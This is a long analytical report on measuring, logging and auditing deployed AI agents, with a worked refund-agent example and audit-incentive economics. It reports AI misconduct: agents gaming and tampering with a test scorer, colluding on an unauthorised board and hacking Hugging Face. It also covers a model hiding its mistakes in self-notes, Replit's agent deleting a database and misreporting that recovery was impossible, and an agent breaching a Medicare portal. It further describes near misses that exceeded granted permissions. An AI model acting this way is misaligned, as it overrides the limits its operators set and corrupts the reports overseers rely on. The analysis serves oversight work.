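| The team has no benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews |

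The 74% is 23 of 31 responses, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 86%. The respondents also weren't a random sample of all developers. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, starting with large technology companies, and advertised the survey at AI events, in an online course on agents and on social media. Some companies don't let their staff take part in such studies. The researchers therefore offer the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

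The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a system. Some had good reasons for not building a benchmark. In regulated fields there was little public data, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. A vendor that customises its agent for every client can't use one set of tasks for all of them. For an agent that handles insurance approvals, the first sign of an error may be a financial loss or a patient's approval coming late.

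An A/B test between two versions of an agent shows which version is better, but not whether either is better than no agent. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. One team interviewed had a personnel agent that replaced a mixture of software and human work, which made a direct technical comparison difficult.

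Among respondents who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. This is weaker support for agents than it seems, because a team that found its agent worse would probably have withdrawn it and so would not have been in the sample.

Pan and colleagues suggest that productivity is the more common aim because teams can measure it quickly by timing the work, whereas a reduction in risk takes much longer to confirm. If so, Holmström and Milgrom's problem starts before anyone sets a bonus, because organisations choose to use agents where they can measure the benefits. Another possible explanation is that the agents of 2025 weren't very good at reducing risk.

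The answers also reflect who was asked. When 29 respondents ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first and 3% (one person) put governance first. The respondents build agents, and a survey of compliance officers might well have produced the opposite order.

### More agents, the same share with higher earnings

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed a broader group for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), with 1,719 respondents at all levels of their organisations in May and June 2026. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share who said their employer was scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller organisations it stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI was unchanged at 37%.

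The question covered every kind of AI and was only about whether it had any effect on earnings, so the additional agents may have increased earnings without changing the 37%. For example, a firm whose gain from AI grew from 1% of earnings to 4% would be in the 37% both years. Some firms may have had growth like this, but probably not much more, because the share reporting "significant" value and at least 5% of earnings from AI also stayed at about 6%. Firms that began scaling agents recently may not have seen the effect yet.

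None of these answers is based on a comparison with similar firms that did not use AI. Respondents had to judge for themselves what AI had contributed, and people are poor at this. METR found that developers who had worked more slowly with AI believed they had worked faster. This is a reason for caution about the 80% of respondents who say AI has improved their own productivity. Forecasts were also inaccurate. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

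Respondents in the 6% group were twice as likely as others to say their organisation had defined processes for measuring the effect of AI. Measurement may have helped these organisations drop projects that weren't working. But an organisation that doesn't measure the effect has no basis for attributing 5% of its earnings to AI, so some equally successful firms may be missing from the group.

### What a log can measure

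A log is a record that software makes as it works, such as the time of each action, the tool the agent used and any message from a person. Unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. From a log, a deployer can count how long an agent works unattended, how often people interrupt it, what they approve, when it hands a task over, and how often somebody reverses what it did. Each of these counts can change for a good reason or a bad one:

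| Change in the log | Good explanation | Bad explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unattended runs | The agent is doing harder tasks | It is stuck or going in circles | Compare success on tasks of similar difficulty |
| Fewer interruptions | The agent has earned trust | People have stopped watching | Plant known errors and see who notices |
| More approvals | The agent proposes fewer bad actions | People approve without reading | Plant known errors |
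| Fewer handovers | The agent solves more cases | It guesses more often | Review a sample of closed cases |
| Fewer reversals | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Nobody finds the mistakes | Review a random sample of all cases |

Suppose the refund shop's staff reread a random half of the agent's decisions and reverse every wrong one they find. If 8% of decisions are wrong, they reverse 4% of the total. A year later, the staff are busier and reread only a random fifth, while the error rate has risen to 10%. Reversals fall to 2% of all decisions, although the agent has become worse. Dividing reversals by the number of decisions reread, instead of by all decisions, gives the correct error rates of 8% and 10%.

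The most detailed published study of usage logs is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Claude Code and the agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it reports the length of turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

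The increase was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that more capable models weren't the only cause. Anthropic's explanations include growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. It also notes that a better model can finish a turn sooner. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so part of the later decline may reflect a change in who used the product rather than in how they used it.

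People who had used Claude Code more were more likely to let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

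Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The company treats the rise among its users as a sign of active supervision and the fall among its staff as a sign of earned trust. Both interpretations may be correct, but evidently the count alone can't confirm either. The interpretation for staff has better support because the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

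Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and in 11% it stopped to get approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. Someone would have to judge individual cases to find out, as with missed and needless handovers.

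### The trouble with counting tool calls

Anthropic could see individual tool calls by its customers' agents but could not reliably link them into sessions. Of 998,481 sampled calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, but a deployer needs the share of tasks that include an irreversible call. If the refund agent makes ten calls for each request and the last one sends money that the shop can't get back, only 10% of its calls are irreversible, but every completed refund includes one. Coding agents add many harmless calls to the total because they read and edit files many times during one job. Almost half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering.

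Claude made these classifications too. Researchers checked a sample and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. The researchers also couldn't tell tests from real use, and they suspect that many of the riskiest actions were tests. Human involvement may also be undercounted, because a customer's staff may have reviewed an agent's work in a later step that Anthropic never saw.

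A second study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, a measure of activity that could reflect either usefulness or slow work. Both studies use data from the same product and company, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### Approval without attention

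*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests Claude Code shows them. Most requests are harmless, so even attentive users would approve nearly all of them. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a user who rejected only those would approve 99.9%, compared with 100% for a user who approved everything without reading it. The approval rate therefore gives almost no information about whether users pay attention, which Anthropic has also tested directly.

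Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic filter, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

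Anthropic used this study to promote auto mode, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The experiment included only one dangerous command per person, so it doesn't show how often the filter blocks safe commands, which is also needed to judge it. Still, the result for human testers is hard to dismiss. Three-quarters of the organisations that answered Pan and colleagues' survey rely on people to check their agents' work, and these checks can fail without leaving a trace in the log.

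How an agent asks for approval seems to affect how often people refuse. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans and 3% of the single actions it presented for approval. A plan is probably easier to judge than a command late in a long series, although users may also reject plans because they have changed their minds.

The refund shop could use the same method with little extra work. Each month, it could add 20 refunds known to be wrong to the review queue, with the payments disabled, and measure what share its staff catch. It could then use that share to correct its reversal figures, as it would correct a model judge's.

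Another of Anthropic's comparisons is weaker because it covers only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm per session would be slightly more common in auto mode (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, against 6.3). Auto mode sessions also tend to run longer, so even rates per session would not be directly comparable.

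### Klarna's first figures

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a company that published early operating figures for its AI agent and later changed course. In February 2024, it announced that a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes, down from 11, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

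In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring customer service staff again so that customers could always reach a person.

Two of Klarna's first figures were about satisfaction and repeat enquiries, but the company had not published a comparison of the assistant with people on the same kinds of request. Suppose, with invented figures, that two-thirds of chats are easy and one-third are hard, and that staff satisfy 90% of customers in the easy chats and 60% in the hard ones, an average of 80%. An assistant that takes over only the easy chats and satisfies 80% of those customers matches the staff average, but staff satisfied 90% of customers in the same kind of chat.

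A drop in repeat enquiries is ambiguous too, because customers may stop writing when the problem is solved or when writing seems pointless. To tell which, Klarna would have needed to follow customers for longer and check whether they paid, complained elsewhere or left. It could also have assigned some chats to staff at random. Figures for conversations handled, minutes and wages are available on the first day, while these other measures take months. Early announcements therefore tend to contain the figures that favour automation, even if nobody intends to mislead.

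### From a count of incidents to a rate

An incident report describes a single event in which an agent caused harm or acted outside its limits. Reports can reveal kinds of failure that no tester thought of, but a count of them is hard to interpret without the number of requests. An agent with 20 incidents in 100,000 requests has more incidents than one with 5 in 1,000, but a lower rate (0.02% compared with 0.5%).

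The recorded rate also depends on how many incidents anyone notices:

recorded rate = true rate × share of incidents noticed.

If the shop notices 12 of the 30 wrong refunds in 1,000 requests, it records a rate of 1.2%. If it then starts comparing every payment with its order database each night and catches 27 of the 30, the recorded rate rises to 2.7%, although the agent hasn't changed. A manager whose bonus depends on a low incident count would have a reason to cancel the nightly comparison.

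On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of models acting in ways it had not intended. The company warned against using the reports to judge how often this happens, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but technical staff decide which ones to publish. The number of reports therefore depends on OpenAI's willingness to publish as much as on its models' behaviour. Holding a high count against the company would give it a reason to publish fewer reports.

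One of the six cases includes a rate. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model sometimes wrote instructions to itself, in summaries of its own work, to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, puts the frequency at 2.15% of monitored summaries, compared with 0.27% during the training of the later GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold difference is far more useful than a count of six reports. The comparison is fair only if the monitoring was equally sensitive for both models. A long task can also produce many summaries, so the share of tasks affected could be higher or lower than the share of summaries.

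### Severity, detection and near misses

A count of incidents doesn't measure their severity, so incident records usually include it. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it compared flagged sessions. An action scored 0 if the user could fully reverse it and it affected only local files. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates an agent's mistakes from a user's bad decisions.

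A severity score can describe the harm an incident caused or the harm it could easily have caused. If the refund agent opens a stranger's file that happens to be empty, the actual harm is close to zero, but the potential harm is not. A deployer should record both, because recording only actual harm underrates dangerous failures that happened to do little damage, while recording only potential harm can make almost any incident look catastrophic.

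Time to detection is how long it takes someone to notice an incident. It matters most for mistakes that continue until someone stops them. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and pays 30 wrong refunds that cost $50 each to repair, the fault costs $1,500 if the shop finds it after one day and $81,000 if the shop finds it after 54 days.

Average detection time, like an incident count, can mislead. The average leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, because they have no detection time. When an organisation searches its old logs and finds some of them, its average gets longer because the organisation has become more thorough. OpenAI discovered one of its six cases after ten days and another after about three weeks, according to the dates in Mediafax, but these figures don't cover any cases it has yet to find.

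A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something hadn't prevented it. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than disasters and usually easier to study. Anthropic describes three from its own offices, all blocked by auto mode. In one, an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down about 2,000 units of running software and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control.

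The number of blocked actions is as ambiguous as the other counts. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the filter works without slowing legitimate tasks. Some of those blocks may have prevented harm, and others may have stopped an agent from doing its job. Someone would have to review a sample of the blocks to estimate the proportions.

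### A deleted database

The database that Replit's coding agent deleted against instructions in July 2025 belonged to the software investor Jason Lemkin. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

According to the agent's account, the loss was permanent, but the recovery limited the lasting damage from what was still a serious violation. An organisation that asks an agent to describe its own mistakes may therefore misjudge their severity, even when the agent admits to them. The incident also doesn't show how often Replit's agent did this, because one deletion would have led to the same headlines whether a hundred or a million users had live databases.

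### Eighty-four days to an email

An OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. It obtained files that were not public. OpenAI says that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government later tabled in parliament:

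| Stage | Australian date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |

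Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date in the United States. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, which also received hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The detection time could be 36 hours, 54 days or 84 days, depending on who is being measured and when the count starts. Services Australia could claim 36 hours, counted from the email, but it never detected the breach on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the government's investigation would look into why its systems had missed the breach. For the party whose system is affected, the figure that matters is the time from the first access until that party can act, including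 every delay on both sides.

OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of past test and training runs. This explains some of the first delay but not the second, when OpenAI already knew about the incident. Its reporting framework, published six days after the email, sets a target of six business days for publishing simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. More complex cases have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware notes that these include incidents affecting a third party, which would explain why the Medicare case was not among the first six reports.

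Delaying publication makes sense because announcing a weakness before the owner has repaired it invites others to exploit it. That is also a reason to tell the owner quickly and in private. A company could meet both of OpenAI's published targets and still leave an affected organisation waiting months to be told, so there should be a separate target for how soon the owner is privately notified.

Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". These judgements are compatible because the known harm was small, but an agent had entered a government system without permission and neither its developer nor the system's owner noticed at the time. An incident record with a single severity field could not show both the small harm and the seriousness of the undetected access.

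### Why the Hugging Face agents did it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of computer-security skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first explanation, reported by The Decoder, was that they wanted to steal the answers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of that work, reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents did look for answers, and others wanted access to shared computing resources.

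The difference affects how a tester should respond. If agents were only after the answers, protecting the answers better might be enough. Agents that are interested in the scorer will still have a reason to attack it when they can't reach the answers. Many of them wrongly expected the scorer to reject obvious cheating, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. This is Goodhart's law without any payment involved, and a deployer could see a milder form of it if the refund agent learned what kind of writing its model judge scores highly. Written reasoning is the best available evidence of an agent's motives, but it may not fully explain the behaviour.

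The case is also hard to count. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A report could record this as one incident, 700 violations or a violation rate of 58%. The rate would be a poor forecast for agents working separately, because these agents recruited and informed one another. A reasonable record would list one incident and give the number of agents involved.

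Such investigations depend on what the company shares. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and did not pay for the work. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which was outside the agreed period. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, and how good the company's own investigation was. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

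## Audits: what they measure and when their results can be trusted

Auditors depend on the organisation they examine for records, as did the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. An audit can also uncover faults that nobody has reported, whereas an investigation starts from a known incident.

### Types of audit

In an internal log review, the deployer's staff read the records of what the agent did. They know the business and can start at once, but they may be judging work they are responsible for. If the team that runs the refund agent also reviews its logs, the review is useful supervision but not an audit in the sense used here.

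An independent audit of a deployed agent covers the agent as its operator runs it, including its instructions, its permissions and the staff who receive its handovers. An outside auditor may also find problems the operator would rather leave hidden. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes an audit of the flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. The program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. A count of completed bookings would not have revealed this. The company's president didn't deny it, and said American had built the system for the resulting gain in market share.

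Certification tests a product or an organisation against a published standard, such as AIUC-1 for AI agents. A certificate saves each buyer from examining every vendor, but it applies only to the version and setup that the certifier examined.

An audit of a model developer examines the company that trains the underlying model, including its risk assessments, security and internal controls. It doesn't test whether the refund agent checks customers' identities, so the shop can't use it in place of an audit of its own agent.

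### An audit of the refund agent

Suppose the shop hires an outside auditor to examine 10,000 requests. As before, the agent solved 70%, handed over 18%, answered 9% wrongly and paid wrong refunds in 3%. The auditor doesn't know these figures.

The auditor and the shop first turn the refund policy into criteria that a stranger could apply. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes numbered rules stating what an agent must do, what it must not do and when it must stop. One rule might be "pay only if the order record confirms that a refund is due". The auditor gives each case a verdict of pass, fail or indeterminate. The auditor counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule excludes the case from the calculation and reports it separately.

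Dropping undecided cases can change an audit's result considerably. If the auditor passes 400 of 500 cases, fails 40 and can't decide on 60, the pass rate is 91% without the undecided cases and 80% with them. An operator that keeps poor records would have more undecided cases, and so could get a better score when they are dropped.

Song also distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. If the order database times out, the agent still doesn't know whether the order exists, so it should state what information is missing and then stop or hand the case over. Song's method is a sensible way to write criteria, but the paper includes no controlled experiment on whether it makes agents more reliable.

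The auditor then needs access to the conversations, the order database, the payment records, and the agent's instructions, permissions and version history. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that testing is difficult for anyone who can see only a system's customer-facing outputs.

The auditor, rather than the shop, should choose which cases to examine. An auditor who draws cases only from the agent's log can't select payments that the log missed, so the payment provider's list is a better starting point for refunds.

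Next, the auditor grades each case without seeing the shop's verdict. In their workflow tests, Ma and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and similarly removed risk labels and correct answers from the records before it read them. For every failure it reported, the agent had to identify where in the workflow the failure arose, how that point contributed, which requirement it broke and which recorded steps proved it. A program checked that the cited steps existed, and a separate assessment determined whether they supported the finding. A finding that failed either check remained a lead to follow up. A human auditor could work to the same standard.

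Suppose the auditor of the refund agent finds 90 faulty cases among 500 and traces them to an outdated help article, failed database lookups and a missing check for earlier refunds. The shop can correct the article, make the agent stop when a lookup fails, and have the payment software block a second refund for the same order.

After the repairs, the auditor tests the agent again. In the pipeline that Ma and colleagues built, one agent repairs the workflow, another reviews the changes, and the workflow then runs again with the same models, task and grading rules. If these changed, a repair might appear to work only because the test had become easier. The re-test also checks that the agent still completes its task. The shop's auditor should also include new cases, in case the repair fixes only the ones in the audit report.

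In that pipeline, the auditor, the repairer and the reviewer are all AI agents and might overlook the same faults. A company that runs it on its own workflow gets a thorough internal review, but still needs an outsider for an independent audit.

### What the audit measures

An audit like this one produces several measures, and the operator can make each of them look better without improving the agent:

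| Measure | Calculation | How to flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions logged | Logged actions ÷ all actions | Leave out systems that keep no log |
| Share of logs reviewed | Records someone has read ÷ records kept | Open records without reading them |
| Findings by severity | Number of faults at each level | Narrow the scope, or merge many faults into one |
| Repeat findings | Earlier findings that recur ÷ all earlier findings | Rename the rule, or don't look there again |
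| Time to repair | Days from the finding to a passed re-test | Stop counting when someone closes the ticket |
| Disagreement | Cases where auditor and operator differ ÷ cases both graded | Show the auditor the operator's verdicts first |

Calculating the share of an agent's actions that were logged requires a separate count of those actions. If the payment provider lists 4,000 refunds and the agent's log contains 3,900, the share is 97.5%. A shop that treats its log as the complete list will always report 100%. The 100 missing refunds may also be the ones that most need checking, for example if they went through a tool that someone connected without permission.

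Reviewers may open most of the logs without reading them carefully. The shop can test this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers notice. Reviewers who open every record but notice only 14% of the errors will find fewer than reviewers who read a random fifth of the records and notice 90% of the errors in them, because the second group finds 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all errors.

The number of findings in an audit depends on its scope and on how the auditor groups mistakes. An audit limited to refunds under $20 might find nothing serious because the expensive mistakes are outside its scope. 300 wrong refunds with the same cause could count as one finding or as 300. The audit report should give the number of causes, the number of cases affected by each, and a list of what the audit left out.

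An overall average should not include findings by severity or the safety score. In an example from Song, a new release raises an agent's accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes it 4% worse at respecting a compliance limit, such as not leaking personal data.

Repeat findings show whether repairs last. Song's rules keep their numbers permanently, and a replacement rule gets a new number, so an auditor can trace the same fault through several years of reports. However, a falling share of repeat findings is weak evidence that repairs are lasting if the later audit had a narrower scope.

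Like average detection time, average time to repair leaves out problems that are still open. If the shop repairs eight of ten findings within 30 days, in an average of ten days, and leaves the other two open for three months, it can still report an average of ten days. The share of findings repaired within 30 days is 80%, because it counts the two open findings as unrepaired.

The direction of disagreement matters as much as the amount. Suppose the shop's staff marked 30 of the 500 cases as faulty, and the auditor marks the same 30 and 60 others. They disagree on 12% of cases, and in every one the staff's verdict favours the shop. Honest mistakes would probably go both ways. If they never disagreed, the auditor might just have copied the shop's verdicts.

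### Correcting for flagged cases

Reviewers often concentrate on cases that software has flagged, for example because of a complaint or an unusually large payment. This is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Suppose the shop's software flags 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, and the auditor samples 200 flagged cases and 300 others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
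|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful failures | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| True failure rate | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Cases in the sample | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Failures in the sample | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Requests that each sampled case represents | 5 | 30 | – |
| Estimated failures | 60 × 5 = 300 | 30 × 30 = 900 | 1,200 |

A reviewer who read only the 1,000 flagged cases would find 300 failures. That is 30% of the cases read and 3% of all 10,000 requests, but the true failure rate across all requests is 12%.

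The auditor's mixed sample is also misleading without a correction, because 90 failures in 500 cases is 18%. The remedy is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If N is the total number of requests, πᵢ is the chance that case i enters the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ/πᵢ.

Each flagged case had a one-in-five chance of selection, so it counts five times, while each other case had a one-in-thirty chance and counts thirty times. The estimate is 1,200/10,000 = 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. It matches the true rate exactly because the example uses average results.

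A purely random sample of 500 would have a slightly narrower margin of error but would give the auditor about 60 failures to study instead of 90. The mixed sample is a reasonable compromise if the auditor records each case's chance of selection. Weighting can't help if unflagged cases had no chance of selection, because the sample then contains no information about them.

### How large a penalty has to be

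Audits can also deter faults, if detection costs the responsible party more than it gains. Suppose a vendor gains G from each fault. Auditors examine a share s of cases and find a share d of the faults in them, and each fault they find costs the vendor a penalty F. The fault doesn't pay when

s × d × F > G, or F > G/(s × d).

If auditors examine 5% of cases and find 80% of the faults in them, they catch 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of all faults, so the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain to deter them. If a vendor earns $0.99 when a customer silently accepts a guess, the penalty must exceed $24.75 for each bad guess the auditors find. If the vendor must also return the fee, the extra penalty only has to exceed 24 times the gain. Auditing 25% of cases would reduce the multiple from 25 to five.

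These penalties remove the vendor's profit from the fault but don't cover the shop's loss. Under the OutcomeShare condition described earlier, the penalty for a wrong refund that costs $50 to repair would be $50/0.04 = $1,250.

Smaller penalties may be enough to deter a deliberate practice, because a vendor that instructs its agent to guess does so across many cases. Auditors have a 4% chance of catching any single bad guess, but a 98% chance (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one in 100. Those 100 guesses earn the vendor $99, so a single penalty of about $101 for the whole practice would remove the expected profit. This calculation assumes that auditors miss bad guesses at random. If they can't recognise this kind of fault, examining more cases won't help.

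An AI agent can't pay a fine, so a person or company has to. Kolt asks who should be liable when an agent causes harm, and treats liability as one of the principles that new legal and technical infrastructure should support. A penalty is most useful when it falls on whoever could have prevented the fault. For the refund agent, that might be the vendor if it wrote an instruction to guess, or the shop if it allowed unlimited payments or ignored an earlier finding. Penalising the employee who approved a refund makes sense only if that person had the time and information to see that it was wrong. The shop can also suspend the agent or reduce its permissions, which limits further harm and may cost the vendor fees.

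Penalties, like bonuses for low incident counts, give the audited party a reason to hide faults. If a missing log entry carries no penalty, the vendor gains by logging less, so the penalty for an unlogged payment should be at least as large as the penalty for an incorrect payment.

### When the audited party pays the auditor

All these calculations assume that auditors report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

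The existing system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, they could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and the researchers estimated that a proper audit would cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

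The two-year trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
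- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these repeat checks showed them to be.

In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Duflo and colleagues state in a summary of the research that auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did.

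Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and comparing each one's reports across the two gave a similar result. This suggests that the change in incentives affected how auditors reported, and that the new system hadn't just attracted more honest ones. Pollution at the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties.

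Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

The conflict of interest is more likely to carry over to AI agents than the size of its effect. An auditor that the refund agent's vendor chooses and pays has the same reason to avoid bad news as the auditors in Gujarat. Their false readings also suggest rechecking audits when many vendors need a 95% pass rate and a surprising number score just above it.

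Repeat checks would be easier for an AI agent than for pollution in one way, because a second auditor can grade exactly the same stored records as the first, whereas pollution can change between visits. But deciding whether a refund agent gave in to an emotional appeal takes judgement, while an instrument can measure particulates. Two honest auditors may disagree, so paying auditors for accuracy requires clear criteria and an agreed way to settle disputes.

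The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could fine them or close them down, and that took part in the study from the start, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds such evaluations. A vendor might not respond to a more truthful audit if no client or regulator acts on it.

### Audit laws

Illinois passed the first US state law requiring independent audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year.

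Developers partly set the criteria for their own audits. Each company has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the law that contains this duty, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer with a vague framework may therefore pass more easily than one with precise limits.

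The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in June 2026 Anthropic proposed broader publication rights for evaluators, who would publish their own review of the developer's risk report and say whether its redactions were appropriate. Anthropic would also be subject to these reviews.

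The Illinois law forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it bans fees that depend on the audit's result. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. The audit provisions also don't require a fixed fee or repeat checks by a second auditor, so they leave out most of what Duflo and colleagues changed.

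*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lists fines for developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a first violation had an even chance of detection, a $1 million fine would offset a gain of up to $500,000, or 0.1% of the lowest annual revenue at which the law applies. For companies this large, a bad audit report may cost more in lost customers than in fines. The first mandatory reports aren't due until 2028, so nobody can yet judge how strict the auditors will be.

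California's governor signed two audit laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary system, and its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no one is required to undergo an audit. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". These organizations may accept market-rate payment from the party they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

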